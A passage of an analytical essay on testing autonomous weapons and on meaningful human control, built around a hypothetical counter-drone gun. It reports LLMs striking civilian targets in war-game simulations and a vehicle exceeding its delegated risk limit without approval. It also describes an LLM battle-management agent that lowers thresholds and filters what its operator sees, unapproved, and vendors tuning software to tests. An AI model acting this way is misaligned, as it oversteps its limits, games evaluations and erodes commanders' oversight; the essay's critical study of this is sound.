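If engineers then retrain the classifier on snowy pictures, they change the same internal values it uses to recognise drones in summer, so it may improve in snow but get worse in sunshine. The directive requires appropriate tests after any change to confirm that critical safety features still work. Its more detailed instructions concern new "operating states", which suits software with a fixed list of modes, but a retrained classifier can keep all its modes and still start labelling the farmer's drone as hostile. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings of a weapon that went through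 senior review can also require repeating both reviews.

The directive also calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly to correct unintended behaviour. If the supplier updates the classifier every month and a full test takes 150 nights, each version will be replaced before its test is finished. The team can shorten the test by replaying thousands of recorded flights to each new version overnight, provided it withholds some of the recordings from the supplier, who may otherwise tune the software to the test. If the gun's heat camera runs separate software, the team also doesn't have to repeat the 3,000 trials of the rule on people and vehicles for each new classifier.

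Engineers increasingly use AI to write ordinary code as well. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The guidance also requires reviews of AI-written tests. This is sensible because a model that gets the 150-metre rule wrong could write both faulty code and a test that the code passes. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, and this record would help the base decide which earlier results still apply.

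### Testing the guard and the gun together

Separate scores for the guard and the classifier don't show how well they work together. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless drones, and the guard, working alone, wrongly flags 200. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both wrongly flag only two drones, so requiring the guard's approval would prevent eight of the ten wrong shots. But the same blurry pictures may mislead both, and if the guard also misjudges all ten drones, his approval prevents none of those shots. He may do worse with the software than alone, since people in the experiments on automation bias often accepted wrong advice.

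For weapons that need senior review, the Pentagon requires a demonstration that people can exercise judgement with the actual screens, training and procedures. The base's gun should be tested the same way. Ordinary guards should take part rather than the supplier's engineers, and some trials should happen without warning late in a night shift. The testers should cut the cable, bring in a seventh drone just after the sixth engagement, and check whether the guard still knows which mode the gun is in, since Patriot operators did not always know this in 2003.

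These trials are hard to run in large numbers because a guard who works through 3,000 of them will learn what to expect. Inserting a wrong label every few minutes would save time, but it would make him more suspicious than he would be after a quiet month at the base. A smaller test with rare errors gives a less precise result, but one closer to how he will behave on duty.

A change to the screen can also invalidate the result. If the supplier replaces "hostile, 95%" with a flashing red box, the classifier makes the same errors, but the guard may catch fewer of them.

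### Measuring legal and ethical conduct

Language models that advise commanders are harder to test than the gun, because they can suggest many actions and there is often no agreed right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark that counts how often such models choose unlawful or doubtful targets.

Toby Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six invented nations in an air conflict over 14 turns. Each nation could choose three actions a turn from a list of 30, including messages, military posturing and strikes. Another language model summarised the results before the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of the three tested models, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

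| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. Dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, serve both civilians and armed forces, so an attack on one may be lawful. The models barely differed on dual-use targets. Only LLaMA and Gemini differed by a statistically reliable amount in the number of civilian strikes, and the region made little difference to that number.

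Drinkall also gave each type of civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three real attacks from the past ten years. The average expected deaths per strike the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Testing each model with a single question would not have revealed this increase.

The results are a good reason not to let these models choose targets unsupervised, but they don't show how often a military system would break the law. With six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns, a simulation could contain 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were at most about 1.4% of that total. The death estimates ignore warnings, the time of day and how many people live nearby, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models. He tested general-purpose models, all of which have since been surpassed by newer ones. An army would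 probably adapt a model and have a person review its advice before any strike.

The scoring also has gaps, since a model that never attacked anything would have a perfect record on civilian targets. The average number of deaths per strike can mislead too. One strike on a hospital scores 210, while 100 strikes on power plants average 10, even though their expected deaths total 1,000. Thirty simulations are also too few to certify a model as safe. Even if none of them contained a civilian strike, they would show only that such strikes occur in fewer than about one simulation in ten.

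DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has two programmes on related problems. One of them, ASIMOV, began in 2024 and aims to develop benchmarks for autonomous systems by measuring how well they follow military values as military scenarios become more ethically difficult. A system that behaves well in an empty desert might fail in a crowded town, so a score would mean little unless the scenario's difficulty were reported with it.

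The other programme, In the Moment, began in 2022 and concerns medical triage, where experts disagree about whom to treat first. It examines whether an algorithm can make decisions as a particular trusted expert would, and whether people are then more willing to delegate to it. In 2024, researchers at Kitware, a software company, published 62 triage scenarios and showed that written instructions could move language models' choices towards attributes such as fairness. People can therefore steer a model's values, at least in written scenarios, but the values they choose may still be wrong. An algorithm that closely resembles an expert will also copy that expert's mistakes.

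### Who does the testing

The Pentagon issued new guidance on testing AI shortly before it cut the office that oversees such tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation published a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the research and engineering office followed with a guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support.

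Under the directive, that office approves operational test plans for major programmes and others that it oversees, and evaluates whether the weapons meet its standards. It has no vote in the senior reviews, but it has a representative on the working group that advises them. With half the staff, it must examine fewer programmes or spend less time on each. It might never oversee a small purchase such as the base's gun.

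New organisations may take over some of this testing. In September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. An office for unmanned systems would handle developmental testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, but Congress had not passed it when the article appeared.

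Putting testing and deployment in one organisation should help soldiers' complaints reach engineers sooner, but the people who judge whether a weapon is ready will also need it to be ready. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that the Pentagon will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut.

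Combat is the most realistic test, but a failure there can kill someone. Combat also makes some errors easier to detect than others. Everyone at the base knows when an attack drone gets past the gun, but if the gun shoots down a harmless drone at night, the wreckage may be too damaged for anyone to tell that it was harmless, and the log will show a successful engagement.

### Too slow or too weak

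The strongest case against long testing is that a base without a counter-drone system is also at risk. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. If drones attack the fuel store next month and the gun would have stopped them, the base will lose its fuel because the gun was still in its 150 nights of trials.

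On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

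Much of this is reasonable. A second service gains little by repeating a sound review of the same gun in the same role. The ten-day limit starts only when the lawyer has the information she needs, so it should not force her to guess at error rates. But a gun tested in an empty desert is being put to a different use when it is placed beside a public road, and someone has to decide whether a retrained classifier is a "material change". If officials require evidence of new risk before they allow a review, they may miss risks that only a review would find.

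The memo also requires officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Considering the harm from delay is fair, but if only refusals need a signed explanation, a cautious official has a reason to approve. Requiring the same explanation for approvals would remove that imbalance.

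The corrected memo also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and it no longer mentions a coordinated fielding review. The deleted line assigned the coordination to a deputy general counsel, and according to a footnote, the correction removed references to that post. The deletion therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon has abolished such reviews.

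Other critics think the process was too weak even before Hegseth tried to speed it up. Human Rights Watch objected that the 2023 directive kept many of the shortcomings of the 2012 version. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague review into a workable procedure without imposing major new limits. The Arms Control Association similarly said that the directive can be read as a road map to approval as well as a set of stricter requirements. Before the revision, however, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the senior review "incredibly rigorous".

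These judgements concern the review's written requirements. Nobody had submitted a weapon for the review by 2021, perhaps because it discouraged dangerous proposals or because developers stayed within the exemptions.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues identify a more basic weakness in current certification procedures, which were developed for conventional weapons and offer few measures suited to AI. They propose extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and helps people decide whether to use lethal force, even if a person makes the final decision. That would cover targeting software, which the directive leaves out because it isn't a weapon. Under the directive, a language model like those in Drinkall's benchmark could suggest targets without going through the senior reviews.

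The army could partly avoid the choice between waiting 150 nights and switching on an unproven gun by installing the gun now and requiring the guard's approval for every shot. Meanwhile, the automatic mode would run in the background, disconnected from the firing circuit, and record when it would have fired. If each of the 100 bases sees five harmless drones a day, the army would collect 3,000 harmless tracks in six days.

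Many of those tracks would come from the same few farmers in the same week's weather, so they would not count as 3,000 independent trials. Someone would also have to find out what each drone was. Six quiet days would provide almost no data on night attacks by five or more drones, the only situation in which the gun may fire by itself. The army would have to stage those attacks, with test drones over the field and a dummy cyclist beside the road.

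## Whether judgement given in advance is enough

Suppose the gun passes its tests and the base commander signs its rules on a Monday. Early on Thursday morning, while the commander is asleep, six attack drones cross the field and the gun shoots them down. The guard watches without pressing anything. People disagree about whether signing the rules on Monday counts as deciding to shoot down those six drones.

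Part of the dispute comes from confusing responsibility with judgement. A soldier who lays a mine is responsible when a lorry drives over it, even though he never saw the lorry or judged whether it was a lawful target. The commander can likewise be responsible for Thursday's shots without having judged any of the six drones. Supporters of advance judgement mostly argue that someone remains responsible, while critics mostly object that nobody looked at the target.

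### The advance control directive

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) makes a detailed case for advance judgement, based on an analogy with medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have written advance care directives, which specify what treatment doctors should give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. Devitt proposes a military equivalent, the "advance control directive", in which a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. The commander would be morally and legally responsible for the result.

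Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, notes that some systems act too fast for people to follow, and others, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, act so rarely that people stop paying attention. She suggests changing the speed of events in simulation. The base commander could spend a morning on a 20-second raid, pausing the simulation when a van turns onto the road.

The directive would list the system's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. On Devitt's account, a commander who signs it is morally responsible only if he is free to decide, knows the relevant facts and is capable of the task. If his staff show him only the favourable test results, his approval doesn't count as his own decision.

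The base's permission rule already covers much of this. A directive would add evidence that the commander understood the rule, such as a record that he had rehearsed a raid with a bus on the road and seen what the gun did. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not recommend any particular weapon.

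### Where the medical comparison breaks

A commander who sets rules in advance is in some ways like a patient who writes a care directive. Both write for a time when they won't be able to decide, and both depend on experts to tell them what may happen. According to Devitt, a care directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with doctors repeatedly rather than once. That would be a good standard for commanders' rules too.

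But Devitt, citing a 2020 article by Morrison, accepts that there is a "wealth of evidence" that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions and that it won't change its mind. That makes the machine's behaviour easier to plan for, but the situation it will face is no easier to plan for, because an enemy will try to change it.

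Consent is a bigger problem. Doctors respect a patient's refusal of a feeding tube because the patient is deciding about his own body. The commander is deciding about other people, and neither the enemy nor a passing cyclist has consented. Devitt considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, takes no personal risk, and answers that the commander risks legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. This is true, but it gives the commander no right to consent for the cyclist. The commander's authority to endanger the cyclist comes from the law of war, which requires the facts of the attack to justify the danger.

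Also, a doctor or relative who reads a care directive can ask whether the patient had the current situation in mind, but nobody asks that about the commander's rules in the seconds before the gun fires. Patients first used directives to refuse treatment, whereas the commander's rule permits force. The comparison therefore supports advance prohibitions, such as never firing across the road when a bus is there, better than it supports advance permission to fire.

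### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people control a weapon in fast combat mainly when they design it. He doubts that an operator can reliably make up for a badly designed system. He would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, but they would not second-guess each shot.

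This division of labour works best for systems that act often. The base's classifier labels many objects a day, so a guard could notice that it had started labelling crop-sprayers as hostile. But the gun might fire by itself on only three nights a year, so if it fires by mistake, there is no earlier pattern of wrong shots for the guard to notice. The guard should therefore monitor the classifier's everyday labels, including those that never lead to a shot.

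Santoro rejects the live override as the main safeguard when the operator has no more information than the system. That condition applies to the guard who has three seconds for each drone, but not to the guard at noon who knows the farmer's habits. A design decision also can't fully replace looking at the target. A designer can decide to accept one failure in 1,000, but someone has to look to find out whether the gun is wrong in a particular case.

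### Commanding a machine

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a different idea. It proposes that armed forces adopt "meaningful human command" in place of "meaningful human control", which it defines as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. A commander would delegate authority by stating his intent, and the machine would act autonomously within that intent and could split its mission into parts to delegate to other machines. This is modelled on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how. Devitt's directive, by contrast, sets out bounded actions for a range of scenarios.

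Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with an invented story. A commander puts a wounded soldier in a driverless vehicle and chooses one of three routes to the hospital. He orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves afterwards, noting that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold to serve the larger purpose of the mission. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly.

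An ambulance should probably have this freedom, since waiting could have killed the soldier. A gun with the same freedom could ignore its most important limits. The commander intends to save the fuel, but he has limited the gun to six engagements in case the swarm is a false alarm. If a seventh drone arrives while the cable is cut, firing would serve his intent but break the limit. An army that adopts this model for weapons would have to separate the limits a machine may relax from those it may not.

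Hepworth and colleagues consider the accountability gap more apparent than real, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. They would base accountability on the whole unit and its established rules instead of on one person's power to override. But the fact that someone always deploys the system doesn't show that this person understood what it would do, or that blaming them would be fair.

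### Judgement on the spot

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses his own mistake to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 he was leading US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

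This is unusual evidence for trusting people. Ramos accepts that software comparing the reports for contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting the software make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers can infer which from context and behaviour, while a computer only compares patterns. His own case doesn't prove this, since he was a trained leader with several sources of information and was still wrong. The case is better evidence about responsibility, because he knew at once that the decision had been his, and the commander who wakes on Thursday to learn what the gun did may not feel that.

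Ramos limits his argument to close combat on the ground. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. The base lies somewhere between these settings, because the sky over the field is nearly empty at night but people can be on the ground below.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue more generally that no rulebook can contain everything a good soldier notices. They add that if engineers could codify these abilities, they probably would have done so already. This is weak support, because engineers also failed for decades to write rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, and trained software now does it easily.

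Their better point is that a soldier should sometimes not attack a lawful target. Suppose five attack drones have missed the base and are drifting away over the field with failing batteries. The gun's rules allow it to fire, and the law might too, but a thoughtful guard would see no reason to send rounds towards the village. The team can add a rule about retreating drones, but it will not think of every such case in advance.

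Wood and Rebera think that people with good character, trained judgement and enough knowledge of a system can use it responsibly even if they don't fully understand how it works. They do not conclude that every shot needs approval. In their view, a great deal depends on who switches on automatic mode, and on whether that person would refuse to do so when it shouldn't be used.

### Each attack and each person

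As Devitt explains, a commander has to assess proportionality personally, although courts compare the assessment with what a reasonable military commander would have done. Scholars disagree about how soon before the attack the commander must make this assessment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that O'Connell and Asaro require a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, while Roorda considers NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks sufficient.

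In a passage that Devitt quotes, Asaro also requires that the person have enough time to deliberate. Against six drones, nobody can both see the targets and have time to think. Devitt gives up seeing the targets to keep the time to think. Someone who insists on both can consistently reply that the gun must hold fire, if they accept that the base may lose its fuel.

The length of the authorisation matters a great deal. A commander who switches on automatic mode at midnight, after checking the weather, the road and the fuel in the store, has assessed something close to a particular attack. Signing once for the whole of June doesn't achieve this, because the tanks may be empty by Thursday. Requiring an officer to renew the permission every night would take perhaps ten minutes. The officer would notice if the tanks were empty, but still wouldn't know about the cyclist who arrives at 01:29.

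Another objection would apply even if the gun never made a mistake. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* lists the failure to respect human dignity among the main objections to these weapons, and attributes the concern to Asaro. On this view, a machine that attacks anyone who matches "adult carrying a rifle" kills a man as a member of a category, and no person has considered him as an individual. Defenders can answer that artillery also kills people nobody has looked at, and critics can reply that this counts against artillery too. The disagreement is about what people owe those they kill, so better sensors won't settle it. The objection has little force against a gun that targets drones, but much more against a sentry robot that targets people.

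### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose the village holds a drone display at midsummer and nobody tells the base. At 00:40, five of the display drones drift over the field, and the classifier labels all of them attack drones with 97% confidence. The woman who runs the display chases them. She is 120 metres from the line of fire, inside the 150-metre limit, but the heat camera misses her in her wet coat. The gun fires and a stray round kills her.

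Andreas Matthias in 2004 and Robert Sparrow in 2007 suggested that such a death could leave a "responsibility gap". It is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. The engineers didn't choose the target, the commander was asleep, and the guard had three seconds for each drone. The gun fired, but it can't be meaningfully punished. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises Sparrow's version as the possibility that neither the human nor the machine is responsible.

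In practice, an investigation would often find someone at fault. Santoro points out that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would extend these distinctions to the people who design, buy and test weapons. If the testers skipped tests with groups of harmless drones to save time, they were negligent. So was the commander if he had seen a poster for the display and left automatic mode on. If everyone was careful, nobody may deserve punishment for the death, as is sometimes true of deaths from rifle fire. Automation adds the danger that ten people each make a small error and none faces serious consequences.

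Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper that discusses AI-driven cyber attacks, identifies two difficulties. The delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander claim that he didn't know what the system would do, and the system itself can't form criminal intent. The paper treats the lack of intent as the harder problem. Even if a commander knew the system's abilities, it may be hard to show that he "should have known" what it would do, a standard in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, because a machine that acts within seconds may give him no warning before the harm. Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would make the state responsible instead. The woman's family might then get compensation without having to prove anyone's guilt, but a careless commander would have less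 reason to fear punishment.

The wrong person may also get the blame. In the log, the guard appears as the person who switched on automatic mode and had the stop button. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt argues that soldiers in this position are not responsible, because they can no longer decide freely, understand the situation or act. Advance approval can put a commander in the same position. If he signs 80 pages he doesn't understand so that the gun can be running by Friday, he takes the blame instead of the people who wrote them.

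### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more exact way to examine such a case, with two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that what the system did can always be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' attitudes to computerised advice, quotes a fuller wording that requires "a proper moral understanding" on that person's part, so a name in a log isn't enough to meet the condition.

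The commander set the 150-metre limit to protect people on the ground. In tests, the gun almost always held fire when someone was that close, so it responded to this reason, though imperfectly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, and on that view one missed person doesn't show that the gun was out of control. The mistake about the drones is worse, because the commander wanted the gun to attack only military objectives and the classifier had never learned to tell a display from an attack. It would probably have made the same mistake at any display, so the gun did not track his reason at all in that situation.

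Tracing also leads to different results for the two errors. The commander knew that the camera might miss someone and accepted that risk, so that part of the death can be traced to him. For the drones, suppose that an engineer at the supplier knew the classifier confused formations of light drones with attackers but had never heard of the village display, while the commander knew about the display but not the confusion. Nobody understood the danger, so tracing fails even though the log contains both their names. A fairly simple remedy is for the engineer to list the classifier's known confusions in the directive and for the commander to check the list against what happens near the base.

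The two conditions do not settle whose reasons should guide the system. The commander wants to save the fuel and the villagers want to be safe in the field, so someone has to decide how far each aim should determine what the gun does.

### When software interprets the order

In the example so far, the rules the gun applies on Thursday are the same ones the commander approved on Monday. Software that interprets his orders could change that. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models that combine sensor data and help manage a battle. Davidovic finds it unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, but she expects their use to grow. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, including for carrying out attacks. Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation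 Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Davidovic identifies four useful features of these agents that also displace human judgement. They take the initiative, including deciding when to ask a person. They interpret unclear orders and reports. They divide a goal into smaller goals and change the priorities as the situation changes. They also remember earlier events, which affects how they read new ones.

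Suppose the commander tells such an agent, "Protect the fuel tonight and don't endanger traffic." The agent turns the camera away from the road to get a better view of the eastern sky. It lowers the required confidence from 95% to 85% because tree shade reduced the classifier's confidence in a real attacker on Tuesday. It also decides that a broken-down bus isn't traffic. Each step might look reasonable, but the commander approved none of them. If the gun then hits the bus, these choices explain the result much better than his order does.

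Davidovic's minimum test is that human judgement must help explain why an outcome happened. She considers the objection that people exercise enough judgement when they develop and test the agent. She accepts that a person need not decide every step, but answers that if neither the developers' nor the commander's intentions can explain the outcome, their judgement is too far removed from it to provide safety or responsibility.

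She doesn't think a final human approval solves this either. She compares it to a police officer giving a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaving out a video that proves his innocence. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent man is charged because of the officer's omission. An agent that selects what the guard sees has similar influence over his decision.

The comparison also raises a difficulty for Davidovic's argument, because human intelligence officers choose what a commander sees, and few people conclude that the commander's judgement no longer matters. The difference seems to be that a commander can question his officers, and an army can punish them for hiding something. An agent can also give reasons when asked, but because it is opaque, nobody can be sure that those are its real reasons. Davidovic makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often agents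 depart from what commanders mean. An army could measure this by giving the same 200 orders and situations to an agent and to the officers who wrote the orders, and comparing their choices.

Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. She prefers stricter testing, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns that insisting on a nominal human role can distract from these measures.

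The base's interlock is a safeguard of this kind. Whatever the agent concludes, the gun won't fire by itself before midnight, outside the field or more than six times, because the interlock checks a clock, a counter and a sensor on the gun's mounting. Other conditions protect people only if the agent can't move the heat camera or adjust the classifier's scores. If it can, the commander still decides in advance when, where and how often the gun may fire by itself, but the agent largely decides what it fires at.
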